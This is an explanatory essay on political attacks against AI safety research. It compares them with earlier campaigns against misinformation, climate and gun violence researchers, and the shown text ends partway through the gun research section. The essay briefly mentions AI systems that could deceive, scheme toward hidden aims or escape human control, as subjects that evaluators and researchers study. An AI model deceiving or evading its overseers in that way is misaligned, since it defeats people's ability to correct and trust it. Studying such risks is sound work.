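# Political attacks on AI safety research: what earlier attacks on science suggest

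## What is AI safety research, and when is criticism of it a political attack?

AI safety research is work on how advanced AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. The harms range from a criminal using a chatbot to plan a cyberattack to a system escaping the control of the people running it. The field is young and small. In 2025 somewhat more than a thousand people worked in it full time, a little more than half of them on technical problems and the rest on law and policy, though any such count misses academics who do the work under another name. Few outsiders noticed the field until 2026. In September of that year, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reported that the Trump administration had begun attacking effective altruism by name, the movement behind much of the field's charitable funding.

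### What the researchers do and where they work

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems act according to human values. Interpretability researchers examine the internals of a trained model to trace how it gets from input to output. Evaluators test what a model can do, such as whether it could break into a bank's network, and how it behaves when it has a reason to deceive. Other people in the field write about standards, liability and treaties, and some of them lobby. The lobbyists matter out of proportion to their number because they turn research findings into proposals for laws.

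Much of the technical work now happens inside the companies that build the systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Cost is a large part of the reason, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, because training a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars, far beyond a university department's means. Company researchers also get, or hope to get, closer access to the newest models, but they give up some freedom. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff closely reviewed drafts, and that most of their comments were about how a paper would look.

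Nonprofits such as METR, Apollo Research and Redwood Research work outside the AI companies. American federal agencies have shown little interest in funding alignment research, so most of these groups depend on donations. Universities were slow to take the subject seriously. Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI dates from 2016, yet David Krueger, a professor in Montreal, says that until quite recently most academics thought the work "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared their suspicion to how people feel about someone recruiting for a religion. People were calling AI safety a cult before the complaint was used in politics.

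Governments run testing institutes too. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. Its American counterpart, the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and, by November 2026, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) put the American centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. The American centre had no permanent leader at the time and had stopped publishing its research.

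### Effective altruism

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar or hour. It grew from the philosopher Peter Singer's 1972 argument that anyone who would ruin their clothes to save a drowning child should also make sacrifices to save lives in foreign countries, since distance makes no moral difference. According to an explainer in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, two finance professionals launched GiveWell in 2007 to measure how much good charities do, and two Oxford philosophers followed in 2009 with Giving What We Can, which asks people to donate at least a tenth of their income. The movement focused first on poverty, then on the suffering of farm animals. In *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*, Singer recalls that other members turned to catastrophes that could end the human species, such as nuclear war, bioterrorism and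 a superintelligent AI. Some of them held that losing every future generation would far outweigh any near-term concern, a view called longtermism.

Longtermists are connected with AI safety research because they funded work on AI risk when few others would. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna and called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, supports nonprofits, university groups and training programmes for new researchers. Transformer, whose own main funder is Coefficient Giving, writes that the effective altruism (EA) community "dominates" the AI safety ecosystem, and describes funders, evaluators and company staff who share offices, friends and sometimes partners. But EA and AI safety are not the same thing. Zachary Robinson, head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, told reporters for AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism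 wants to tell its own story* (2026) that it would be "false to say EA is AI safety", since AI gets the most emphasis at the moment but global health and development has for years received much more money. The movement has no leader who could give orders to a laboratory. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has many effective altruists around him but says he is not part of the movement. A computer scientist can also study deception in language models without having a view on EA's other causes, such as malaria nets.

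### What the critics argue

Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the defence software company Palantir, compares AI safety to Marxism-Leninism in remarks quoted in ABC Color's *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (2026). He argues that the old vanguard claimed privileged knowledge of where history was bound to go, that the new one claims privileged knowledge of where humanity will probably go, and that both conclude a small enlightened group must restrict everybody else for their own good. The comparison is too broad, since it would also apply to epidemiologists and aviation regulators, who restrict people on the basis of probabilities that few of those people can check. It does identify a real problem, though, because a public that cannot check the probabilities has to trust the people who produce them, and it is entitled to ask why it should.

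*How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, an article in the conservative student newspaper The Stanford Review, makes a version of this argument that focuses more on organisations. It alleges that political committees, philanthropies, research nonprofits and advocacy groups acted as one network to win public support for a government-imposed AI slowdown. Much of its evidence consists of past jobs, donations and accounts on an online forum. That would show that people knew each other and shared funders, but it would take more evidence to show that they had a plan.

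The basic position doesn't depend on the Marxism or the conspiracy, and it is hard to dispute. The field wants laws that would bind companies and might slow a technology that many people want. Private donors pay for much of the research behind those proposals. Researchers often publish on preprint servers and web forums, before peer review or without it, so the usual outside check is weak. A field that seeks to shape law under these conditions should expect questions about who paid, who gains and who checked the results.

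Academics elsewhere have accepted the same principle when the money came from the other side of politics. *Freedom to Bully* (Halpern, 2015), a study for the Union of Concerned Scientists, describes students at the University of Kansas who sought an economics lecturer's emails about his relationship with the billionaire Koch brothers. The American Association of University Professors had strongly criticized sweeping demands for academics' mail, but it helped raise money for this request because it considered funding relationships a legitimate subject of inquiry. The same reasoning applies to Moskovitz's funding of AI safety research.

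### The instruments of attack

A targeted backlash is an organised effort to discredit, defund or legally burden a research field because of what its findings imply for policy. The people behind one have a fairly standard set of instruments:

- Funding ban: a law or budget clause that forbids spending public money on a topic or a type of institution.
- Grant cancellation: a funder's decision to end an award before the researchers have finished the work.
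- Legislative inquiry: an investigation by lawmakers, through letters, hearings or a subpoena (a legally enforceable demand for documents or testimony, which agencies and parties to lawsuits can also issue).
- Lawsuit: a court claim against researchers or their employer, which costs them time and legal fees even if they win.
- Records request: a demand, under a freedom-of-information law, for documents that a public body holds, including a state university.
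- Leaked mail: private correspondence that somebody steals or passes on for publication.
- Hostile label: a name that dismisses people before anyone hears their argument, such as "doomer" for those who warn that AI could cause catastrophe.
- Campaign money: election spending that rewards or punishes politicians for their position on a field's proposals, often through a super PAC, a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them.

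Which of these attacks can affect researchers depends on where they work. Halpern points out an oddity in American records laws. In some states, a professor at a public university cannot keep correspondence private even when a private grant pays for the project, while a professor at a private university can keep it private even with federal money. A nonprofit has little to fear from a records request but much to fear from a subpoena or a nervous donor.

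Nearly every method on the list also has honest uses, so the method alone does not show whether an attack is under way. In 1987 the *Denver Post* went to court for University of Colorado documents while investigating alleged improper payments by Saudi Arabia to university staff and regents, and won. *Public access to scientists' email increasingly politicized* (Physics Today, 2015) recounts how the *New York Times* used academics' emails that year to expose ties between university researchers and the biotechnology industry. Investigative reporting on AI safety is legitimate in the same way, including the *Washington Examiner*'s November 2025 story about a nonprofit with EA links that had placed fellows in government offices.

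### Telling scrutiny from attack

Ordinary critics dispute methods, results or priorities, and have no power to compel anything. In legitimate oversight, a body with authority seeks information it needs for a decision it is entitled to make. Members of Congress did this in August 2026, when they began asking why CAISI had stopped releasing its reports on how safely AI systems performed. Four questions help to distinguish ordinary criticism and legitimate oversight from a targeted backlash.

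One sign that criticism is a political attack is that it singles out a person or group. A rule that every witness before a committee must name their funders treats AI safety researchers and their opponents alike, while a rule that applies only to one movement's grantees does not. Deborah Swackhamer was one of several scientists studying toxaphene, a toxic chemical, in the Great Lakes in the 1990s. Lawyers for a client who never came forward demanded fifteen years of her papers. Unlike her colleagues, she was married to an official at the Environmental Protection Agency who had pushed the agency to fund the research, a relationship the couple had always disclosed. The requests stopped as soon as a newspaper looked into them. She later produced a study that vindicated the paper industry. The psychologist Stephan Lewandowsky, himself a target of records requests, proposed in *Transparency and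 Scrutiny vs. Harassment and Intimidation*, on the blog Shaping Tomorrow's World, that if scientists must disclose funding and conflicts of interest, the people demanding their data should do the same.

*Does the demand fit its stated purpose?* Scientists at the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution who estimated the flow of oil from the Deepwater Horizon spill gave BP 50,000 pages of data and information on their methods. BP said it needed to verify their work, and it persuaded a judge to order the release of more than 3,000 private emails as well. The emails could add little to a check of the arithmetic. American constitutional law has a similar test. In *Watkins v. United States* (1957, reproduced on Justia), the Supreme Court held that Congress has no power "to expose for the sake of exposure". But Chief Justice Warren also wrote in that case that the power to investigate is broad and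 extends to defects in the country's "social, economic or political system" (Justia, *Congressional Investigations*). A committee drafting an AI bill can easily justify asking who funds its witnesses, but it would struggle to justify asking for ten years of their correspondence.

*Are the findings under attack, or the people?* Transformer quotes a group of researchers who warned that studies of "scheming", in which an AI system supposedly pursues hidden aims, could repeat the failures of ape-language research fifty years ago. They point out that a small and tight-knit set of authors writes most of the papers, but only to explain a particular error, the over-reading of ambiguous behaviour. Those authors can respond with better experiments, whereas no experiment can answer a charge of belonging to a cult. Criticism about conflicts of interest falls between these two cases, since a conflict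 is a good reason to check a result more carefully but not to dismiss it unchecked.

*Does the penalty come before any finding of fault?* The US Constitution forbids bills of attainder, which the Congressional Research Service's *Bills of Attainder* defines, in the Supreme Court's words, as laws that determine guilt and punish an identifiable individual without a trial. The ban applies only to legislatures, so it doesn't cover an agency that cancels a grant on suspicion, but the same question applies. Sometimes the process is itself the penalty. On the day the epidemiologist Steve Wing published a study of people living near industrial hog farms, the North Carolina Pork Council demanded all his materials, including the identities of participants he had promised to keep confidential. An assistant professor at another university told Wing that he was dropping his own hog-farm research for fear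 of never getting tenure. This is a chilling effect, in which researchers avoid a topic or change how they describe it because they fear attack, without being ordered to.

Most of these cases come from Halpern, who writes for a scientists' advocacy group and chose them to make a point, although he counts environmental and animal-rights groups among the offenders. There is also a serious objection to drawing up tests at all. After Lewandowsky and the psychologist Dorothy Bishop published a list of warning signs in *Nature*, Pearce, Hartley and Nerlich (2016) replied in *Reviewing the evidence on transparency in science* that general rules for legitimate criticism risk doing more harm than good. They argued that such rules reduce very different disputes to researchers against critics and leave the public out. In their best example, medical experts claimed that removing the ovaries had no significant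 side effects, and online commenters who described their own experience proved them wrong. A test that marked down amateurs would have wrongly discounted those commenters. Lewandowsky himself says the warning signs are not definite criteria. It is safer to apply the four questions to a single act, such as one letter or one budget clause, than to a critic's whole character, because the same critic can make both fair and punitive requests.

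Two invented cases show how the four questions work. In the first, a state university laboratory publishes a paper reporting that a popular chatbot helped testers plan an attack on a water system. A legislator responds with a budget clause that bars state money for "researchers associated with effective altruism", and demands every email the paper's two authors have sent since 2016. He says he is protecting taxpayers, but a private grant paid for the study. He does not dispute the result, and the clause takes effect before any audit. His response fails on all four questions, and it would still be a targeted backlash if the paper turned out to be wrong.

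Suppose a congressional committee is drafting a bill that would require independent testing of AI models. A nonprofit that would probably win some of the testing work has testified for the bill, and its largest donor also funds the campaign to pass it. The committee's chair, who has called the group "doomers" on television, writes to ask for the names of its donors, its contracts with AI companies, records of its contacts with the agency that would run the scheme, and all its internal messages about the bill. He sends no such request to the industry association that testified against the bill.

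The requests for donors, contracts and agency contacts fit the inquiry's purpose well, and a good chair of either party would make them. The request for internal messages does not fit, and the chair's failure to write to the industry association is a bad sign, as is the name-calling. But the letter is not legally binding, and nobody has suffered a penalty beyond a lawyer's bill. So far this is legitimate oversight with one punitive request, and the nonprofit would do well to answer the first three requests in full and contest the fourth. If the chair accepts that narrower answer and writes to the industry association as well, the complaint of persecution no longer holds. If he leaks the messages, or calls for the group to lose its tax exemption before the committee has reported, the inquiry has become a backlash.

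## What happened to misinformation research?

Misinformation research, the study of how false or misleading claims spread, mostly online, and of what might slow them down, is the closest precedent for AI safety research. The field was young, a handful of university centres and nonprofits did much of the work, and some of its leaders dealt directly with federal agencies and technology companies. Opponents accused them of censoring Americans on the government's behalf. Critics can make the same accusation against AI safety groups that advise federal agencies. The attacks on misinformation research began in late 2022 and had done most of their damage by mid-2024, two years before a court looked at the researchers' records and dismissed the main lawsuit against them.

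### The Election Integrity Partnership

Four organisations formed the Election Integrity Partnership on 26 July 2020, a hundred days before the presidential election. They were the Stanford Internet Observatory, the University of Washington's Center for an Informed Public, the research company Graphika and the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab. According to the partnership's final report, *The Long Fuse*, it aimed to help researchers, election officials, government agencies, civil society groups and social media platforms exchange information in real time. It covered only claims that might deter people from voting or persuade them that the result was fraudulent. About 120 people worked on the project (University of Washington, 2021).

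Renée DiResta, who helped to lead it from Stanford, described the procedure in *Happy July 4! We beat Stephen Miller in court* (2026), a post in her newsletter, Agents of Influence. An analyst who came across a rumour, such as one about ballots in a dumpster, opened a case file (a "ticket") in ordinary project-management software. Most of the analysts were undergraduates. Outsiders could send tips, and the researchers invited both national party committees to do so. When a post seemed to break a platform's own election rules in a significant way, the researchers sometimes passed the ticket to the platform, which decided what to do. By DiResta's account, the platforms took no action in about two-thirds of cases and otherwise mostly added a warning label. She says the little they removed was almost entirely threats of violence, phishing and fake official accounts.

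She and some of her colleagues then ran the Virality Project, which for a few months published briefings on rumours about Covid-19 vaccines so that health officials could respond to them. It sent the platforms few tickets.

### From a blog to a federal court

In late 2022 Mike Benz, a former Trump administration official, started a blog under the name Foundation for Freedom Online. He claimed that the partnership had got 22 million tweets censored. That number came from the researchers' published count, made after the election, of the tweets that spread the most viral rumours of 2020. They had not reported 22 million tweets to anyone.

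Elon Musk had just bought Twitter and given a group of journalists access to its internal documents, which they published as the "Twitter Files". DiResta says two of them, Matt Taibbi and Michael Shellenberger, repeated Benz's allegations as though the documents had confirmed them, and that Musk then spread the story to millions of people. Taibbi also mocked misinformation research as a second career for counterterrorism veterans in Racket News' *The Tragic Victimhood of "Disinformation Experts"*.

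In 2023 Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, used the accusations to justify subpoenas for the researchers' documents. That November the committee released a staff report with "Pseudo-experts and Bureaucrats" in its title. America First Legal, a conservative litigation group founded by Trump's adviser Stephen Miller, had already filed a lawsuit, *Hines v. Stamos*, on 2 May. The suit named nine defendants, including Stanford, Graphika, the Atlantic Council, DiResta and Kate Starbird of the University of Washington. It relied on Benz and sought damages for a class of "millions". The group said in a press release that the defendants had "surveilled" 859 million tweets and "tracked" 22 million as misinformation.

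A misreading of one statistic had gone from a blog to the press, to Congress and into a legal complaint, and each retelling made it look better supported. Most of this history comes from DiResta, an angry defendant, but anyone can check the origin of the 22 million figure in the partnership's report.

### The critics' best evidence and the researchers' answer

The critics also had better material. In a summary of *The Long Fuse*, the partnership said it had "bridged the gap between government and civil society" and helped strengthen the platforms' rules on election misinformation. InfluenceWatch, a website that profiles groups from a conservative standpoint, traces the idea to four Stanford students interning at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) that helps protect elections. Fox News reported that a director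 at the Atlantic Council's lab told colleagues in an email of 31 July 2020 that the partnership had come about "at the request of DHS/CISA".

The committee also published several hundred of the tickets, and The Maine Wire (2023), a conservative regional site, summarised the committee staff's findings. Outside parties, including the federal government, could submit reports. Analysts looked for similar posts on other platforms and sent the results to the companies, often with a recommendation. The subjects included Donald Trump, Senator Thom Tillis, Sean Hannity and the satirical site the Babylon Bee, and the committee's staff wrote that the tickets had flagged true information and jokes. The Maine Wire reported that in September 2020 Twitter removed posts about ballots in a dumpster in Sonoma, California, an hour after a ticket.

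The strongest version of the argument does not need a conspiracy. The First Amendment stops the government from suppressing lawful speech, but it doesn't bind private parties. Suppose an agency encourages the creation of a private body and introduces it to election officials. The officials send the body complaints, which it forwards to companies that the government also regulates. Someone whose post is then removed has lost something the government could not have taken directly, and will probably never learn why. Congress had good reason to look into that, because CISA is a federal agency and answers to Congress. The University of Washington is a state university, so the First Amendment does apply to it. Techdirt's *Censorship Lawsuit Against Disinformation Researchers Dismissed* (2026) is therefore too quick to reply that academic researchers cannot censor anyone because they are not the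 government.

DiResta (2026) gives a fuller account in *Hines v. Stamos, Dismissed in Full*. She says the 2020 partnership and the Virality Project received no federal money, and that Stanford took the idea to CISA. By her account, CISA introduced the researchers to state and local officials but had its own direct lines to the platforms, so it didn't need a go-between. She says the email's author had played no part in setting up the project, was competing with colleagues for resources, and clarified the remark when Congress questioned him. InfluenceWatch does say that the partnership "has since" received federal funding through its founding organisations. Both claims can be true, because DiResta's denial concerns 2020.

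DiResta's answer is convincing on money and coercion but weaker on openness. She says the researchers did none of this in secret, since they published constantly, but the tickets were not public until the committee released them. The Sonoma ticket may well have prompted Twitter to look at those posts, although an hour's gap cannot show whether Twitter felt any pressure to remove them.

### What the Supreme Court decided

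Missouri, Louisiana and five social media users had meanwhile sued dozens of federal officials, alleging that the Biden administration had pressured the platforms into suppressing posts about Covid-19 and the 2020 election. The researchers were not defendants in this case. On 4 July 2023 Terry Doughty, a federal judge in Louisiana, granted a broad injunction that limited officials' contact with the platforms. If the allegations were true, he wrote, the case arguably involved "the most massive attack against free speech in United States' history". An appeals court later narrowed the injunction.

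On 26 June 2024 the U.S. Supreme Court threw out what remained of the injunction by six votes to three, in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024). The majority ruled on standing, the right to bring a case. A plaintiff must show a concrete injury, caused by the defendant, that a court order would remedy. The plaintiffs had sued officials over posts that platforms had restricted, and they wanted an order about future conduct. They therefore had to show a substantial risk that a platform would soon restrict at least one of them because of something one of the officials did.

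The plaintiffs could not show that the government had caused the restrictions they complained of. The two states relied on a Louisiana legislator's Facebook post, but never said when Facebook had acted against it. Jim Hoft, who runs the news site The Gateway Pundit, blamed the FBI for a restriction that Twitter had imposed under its own rule against posting private intimate images. Jill Hines, a Louisiana health activist, had the best claim, but Facebook had begun restricting her before nearly all of its contacts with the White House and the health agencies. Those contacts had largely died down by the time she sued in 2022.

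The Court did not decide whether any official had broken the First Amendment, or where persuasion turns into coercion. It accepted that officials had played a role in some of the platforms' decisions. According to The Christian Science Monitor, Justice Alito argued in dissent that the plaintiffs did have standing and called the case one of the most important on free speech in years. *The Hidden Merits Ruling in Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), on Michael Dorf's legal blog Dorf on Law, finds a hint about the merits in the majority's corrections of the lower court. The lower court had found that Facebook agreed to censor posts that broke none of its rules, when Facebook had in fact explained that some posts did not qualify for removal but did qualify for milder measures. The majority called many of the lower court's findings "clearly erroneous", so the hint is probably real, but it isn't binding.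 Techdirt overstates the ruling when it claims that the justices repeatedly found no evidence of any censorship effort.

### What the process cost

*Hines v. Stamos* lasted more than three years and never got past the question of whether the Louisiana court could hear it. Hines was a plaintiff in this suit too, and because she lived in Louisiana, it also went to Judge Doughty. DiResta says that she and her colleagues had never heard of Hines. In December 2024 Doughty let the plaintiffs demand documents to test whether the defendants had targeted people in Louisiana, so the researchers had to search their records to prove that they had not. In his 2023 opinion, Doughty had written four times that DiResta described the partnership as a way to "get around" unclear legal authorities. She says she never said it, but she kept fairly quiet because he was also judging the case against her.

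Few of the people involved have published their legal costs. Nina Jankowicz, a disinformation specialist who briefly ran an advisory board at the Department of Homeland Security, says in MS NOW's *What it was like being 36 weeks pregnant and getting death threats* that she had spent tens of thousands of dollars on a protective order against a stalker, her defence in a civil suit and a lawyer for Jordan's inquiry. She left the government within weeks of being named in the Missouri case, which ended her part in it, but her family was still receiving regular threats 25 months later. DiResta says only that her own case took "an extraordinary amount of time and money".

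The staff losses are easier to see. Techdirt reports that many of the researchers cut back their work or changed jobs, and that the Stanford Internet Observatory effectively shut down because it had become such a target. Stanford disputed that it was closing the observatory and said some of its work, including child safety research, would continue. In 2024 the university did not renew DiResta's contract, and she is now at Georgetown. Techdirt firmly sides with the researchers and blames the litigation, but the House inquiry was running at the same time, and nobody can say how much each contributed. Stanford had given up most of its election work before any court had ruled on what the researchers did.

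Platforms and agencies also pulled back. Maryland Matters' *How U.S. House Speaker Mike Johnson helped derail a fight* describes how Musk's company X eliminated its election integrity team, and how a federal programme that answered false rumours about voting seemed to be fading. Experts quoted in the article attributed the platforms' retreat partly to Republican anger. Layoffs had also reduced the moderation teams.

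### Since January 2025

On his first day back in office, 20 January 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14149, "Restoring Freedom of Speech and Ending Federal Censorship". It states as fact that the previous administration had infringed Americans' speech rights "under the guise" of fighting misinformation, a question the Supreme Court had left open seven months earlier, and it directs the attorney general to investigate. In April the National Science Foundation, the main federal funder of university research outside medicine, announced that it would no longer support work on combating misinformation that could be used to infringe protected speech, wording close to the order's. It also began cancelling existing grants, hundreds within weeks, though most concerned other subjects the administration disliked, especially diversity programmes. The foundation had turned the order's accusation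 into a funding rule, and a researcher whose project ended under it had no hearing on whether the project had censored anybody.

The State Department closed what was left of its counter-propaganda office, the Global Engagement Center, in the same month. Congress had already ended the centre's funding in late 2024, after conservative news outlets sued over its support for companies that rated the outlets' reliability.

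By then the Justice Department agreed with the people suing the government. Jayanta Bhattacharya, one of the original plaintiffs in the Missouri case, had to withdraw because he had become director of the National Institutes of Health, a defendant. The two sides settled in March 2026. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana's *Consent Decree* bars the Surgeon General, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and CISA from threatening five named platforms with punishment to make them suppress speech. The ban lasts ten years and covers only the plaintiffs' own posts. Agencies may still tell a platform that a post is false. The settlement contains no admission that the allegations were true, and it states that the Supreme Court never ruled on the merits.

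*Schmitt Celebrates Historic First Amendment Victory in Landmark Missouri V. Biden Case* (2026), from Sen. Eric Schmitt's office, carried the subheading "Settlement Concludes Federal Government Censored Americans' Protected Speech". Schmitt had brought the suit as Missouri's attorney general. In *What the Murthy v. Missouri and Daily Wire Consent Decrees Do—and Don’t—Establish*, DiResta (2026) argues that a settlement normally records a compromise between real opponents, but here the defendant wanted to lose. She has an obvious interest in that reading, but the text of the decree supports her main point. A second settlement, in April, went further by barring the State Department until 2036 from funding or promoting tools meant to suppress or "fact-check" Americans' protected speech.

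The government has also targeted individuals. In February 2026 the State Department filed a court record that calls Imran Ahmed, head of the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a "key collaborator" in censorship by the Biden administration. *The Government Just Admitted It Censored Americans* (sayerji, 2026), which describes the filing, was written by a man who is suing Ahmed, and the department's statement is one party's position in a lawsuit. The statement does cite leaked documents in which Ahmed's group listed "kill Musk's Twitter" among its priorities. That phrase is damaging for an organisation that presents its reports as research, and it is far more hostile than anything the critics found in the Election Integrity Partnership's files.

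Judge Doughty dismissed *Hines v. Stamos* on 1 July 2026 for lack of standing and jurisdiction. The dismissal was without prejudice, so the plaintiffs could try again elsewhere. According to the records, Hines's content had appeared in only one ticket. An outsider had submitted a list of pages that included her Facebook group, and the analyst marked it out of scope and took no further action. Nineteen tickets involved The Gateway Pundit, and in one of those Facebook had labelled the post hours before the researchers flagged it. The judge agreed that there was no factual basis for saying that either project had coerced a platform to censor the two plaintiffs, but his finding covers only them. DiResta complained that the suit's filing had received far more coverage than its dismissal. She found that a number of AI search tools still had no information about the ruling several days later.

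## What happened to climate science, gun violence research and tobacco research?

The attacks on climate science, gun violence research and tobacco research are older than the one on misinformation research, so their outcomes are clearer. Investigators and judges mostly sided with the climate scientists, though the investigators also found real faults. Gun violence researchers lost most of their funding from the main federal health agency for more than twenty years because of one sentence in a spending bill and a small budget cut. The best-known researcher on the tobacco industry kept his federal grant, and internal documents eventually exposed the companies behind the campaign against him.

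### The East Anglia emails

The Climatic Research Unit at the University of East Anglia had three full-time academics, but it maintained one of the main records of global land temperature. Its staff also helped write the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science for governments. If the unit's findings were right, governments had reason to restrict coal and oil. That threatened the companies that sold them and offended people who distrusted regulation on that scale.

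On 17 November 2009, someone announced on a climate-sceptic blog the release of more than 1,000 emails, along with code and documents, from the University of East Anglia's Climatic Research Unit. The material came from a back-up server. Bloggers and some politicians said the emails showed scientists manipulating data, keeping rival papers out of print and evading records requests. Phil Jones, the unit's director, stepped aside on 1 December. Delegates referred to the material extensively at the Copenhagen climate summit later that month. Norfolk police closed their investigation in 2012 without identifying the thief.

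A parliamentary committee held an inquiry, and the university commissioned two more, one on the unit's science and one on its conduct. The conduct inquiry, led by the retired civil servant Sir Muir Russell, was the most thorough. In *The Independent Climate Change E-mails Review*, Russell, Boulton and colleagues (2010) tested the central accusation by downloading weather station data from the original sources and running their own analysis. The warming trend appeared with different selections of stations, and with adjusted or unadjusted data. Any independent researcher could have done the same analysis, so the unit was in no position to hide or alter the record. Russell and colleagues concluded that the scientists' "rigour and honesty" were not in doubt, and found no evidence that the scientists had subverted peer review in the three cases examined.

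The most notorious email described a "trick" to "hide the decline" in a graph that Jones had supplied for a 1999 World Meteorological Organization report. Certain tree rings track temperature well until about 1960 and then suggest cooling that thermometers do not show. Jones cut off the tree-ring series and joined thermometer readings to it. Russell and colleagues said that cutting or splicing data is not misleading in itself, but that this graph was misleading because neither the caption nor the text explained what Jones had done. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *The disclosure of climate data from the Climatic Research Unit* (2010) accepted that the phrases were colloquial and not part of a systematic attempt to mislead. Both judgements are reasonable, because scientists had discussed the tree-ring problem openly in the literature, but someone who saw only the graph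 would not have known about it.

The unit's record on openness was much worse. When one man asked for a list of the stations behind the temperature record, the university told him, in effect, that the information was somewhere in two very large public datasets. After he appealed, it promised him the list but took about six more months to provide it. Most of the underlying data was already public, so the refusal protected very little and made the unit look as if it had something to hide.

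The university said that hostile requesters had overwhelmed it. It received four records requests about the unit in 2007, two in 2008 and 107 in 2009, including 61 in July alone. Lord Lawson, who chaired a sceptical think tank, told the committee that the evasion had come before the flood of requests. Russell and colleagues largely agreed. They called the summer's requests an orchestrated campaign, but said the unit had helped create the conditions for it by being unhelpful earlier. They also warned that such a campaign could overwhelm a small research group. Richard Thomas, a former information commissioner, did not think 61 requests was a huge number.

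Jones had also asked colleagues to delete emails. In May 2008 he asked Michael Mann, an American climate scientist, to delete any correspondence with a colleague about the latest IPCC report. Russell and colleagues called this "clear incitement" but said they had seen no attempt to delete anything already requested. That finding looks generous because, according to evidence before the parliamentary committee, Jones had forwarded a request for emails about the same IPCC report to Mann and others about three weeks earlier. The deputy information commissioner said publicly that the university had mishandled the requests, but that the six-month limit for a prosecution had passed. The committee criticised his office for saying more than it could substantiate, but also found prima facie evidence that the unit had broken the law.

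Critics attacked the inquiries too. Montford argued in *Climategate Inquiries*, a report for Lawson's think tank, that all three were hurried, and that the Royal Society, which helped to choose the papers for the scientific inquiry, had let the unit suggest them. The complaint about independence has some force, because the university had chosen Russell and one member of his team had worked there until 1986. Another member, the editor of *Nature*, resigned on the day of the launch over an interview in which he had already defended the scientists. The panel's independence matters for judgements about motive, which the public has to take on trust, but much less for the temperature record, which anyone can recalculate. The Washington Times (2010) reported that Jones returned to a comparable post at the unit in July 2010.

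### Virginia's demand for Michael Mann's records

Mann was already a target because he had helped produce the "hockey stick" graph, which shows temperatures staying fairly flat for centuries and then rising steeply in the twentieth century. He taught at the University of Virginia from 1999 to 2005. On 23 April 2010 Ken Cuccinelli, the state's Republican attorney general, served the university with two civil investigative demands, which work much like subpoenas. Cuccinelli used the Virginia Fraud Against Taxpayers Act, a law meant for people who cheat the state out of money. He wanted documents on five research grants, together worth about $466,000, and Mann's correspondence with nearly 40 people over eleven years, according to the University of Virginia.

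Physics Today's *UVa decides to fight AG's demands* (2010) reported that the University of Virginia's governing board at first seemed ready to comply with Attorney General Cuccinelli's demands. Faculty members protested, the president hired a large law firm, and the university went to court on the last day it could. In August Judge Paul Peatross set the demands aside because Cuccinelli had not stated in them what Mann was supposed to have done wrong. Cuccinelli appealed, and in September he served a narrower demand about a single $214,700 grant that the university itself had given to Mann and two other researchers.

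The Supreme Court of Virginia ended the matter on 2 March 2012. The fraud act lets the attorney general demand documents from any "person", which it defines to include corporations, and the university is legally a public corporation. But in *Cuccinelli v. Rector and Visitors of University of Virginia*, Justice Millette (2012) wrote for the majority that a general law does not bind state agencies unless it includes them expressly or by necessary implication. The court therefore ruled that the university was not a "person" under the act, and it barred Cuccinelli from trying again under the act.

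The university won completely, but on narrow grounds. The majority did not decide whether academic freedom protects a professor's letters or whether Cuccinelli had any reason to suspect fraud. A private university could not have used the same argument. Justice McClanahan, who dissented in part, thought that the act did cover the university and would have let Cuccinelli draft a better demand. But she too found that the existing demand failed to say what he suspected was false, and no judge upheld it in nearly two years.

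A private group, the American Tradition Institute, then sought Mann's emails through the state's records law. JURIST's *Virginia high court holds emails exempt from state Freedom of Information Act* (2014) reported that the same court also rejected that request and made the group pay for the university's search.

In 2012 Mann also sued two writers who had accused him of fraud and compared him to a convicted child molester. In 2024, after twelve years of litigation, a jury unanimously found for him. Hotez's *Support Scientists Who Stand Up* (2025), an essay that Mann co-wrote, presents the verdict as a victory for science. It mentions that appeals continue, but not that a judge had already cut the largest award from $1 million to $5,000. Mann helped to set up a legal defence fund for other climate scientists as well.

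### Gun violence research and the Dickey Amendment

In October 1993 the emergency physician Arthur Kellermann and colleagues published *Gun Ownership as a Risk Factor for Homicide in the Home* in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The researchers used interviews to compare the households of 388 people killed in their own homes in three American counties with those of neighbours of the same sex and race and a similar age. After adjusting for illegal drug use, a history of fights at home and other risks, they found that a household with a gun was 2.7 times as likely to have had a homicide. Nearly all of the extra risk came from killings by relatives or intimate acquaintances.

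A study funded by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, suggested that keeping a gun at home makes people less safe, although many Americans keep one because they believe it makes them safer. The National Rifle Association (NRA), the main gun owners' lobby, campaigned to close the CDC's injury research centre.

The NRA's side had serious arguments. People may buy a gun because they are already in danger, and Kellermann and colleagues acknowledged that this might account for some of the association. Their figure also doesn't count burglars scared away by a gun. The CDC's conduct gave opponents another argument. Mark Rosenberg, who led its injury centre, told the *Washington Post* in 1994 that he wanted Americans to see guns as they had come to see cigarettes. In *Reason* magazine in 1997, Kates, Schaffer and Waters pointed to a newsletter,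 partly paid for with CDC money, that suggested picketing gun manufacturers. Gun owners could fairly object to their taxes paying for that.

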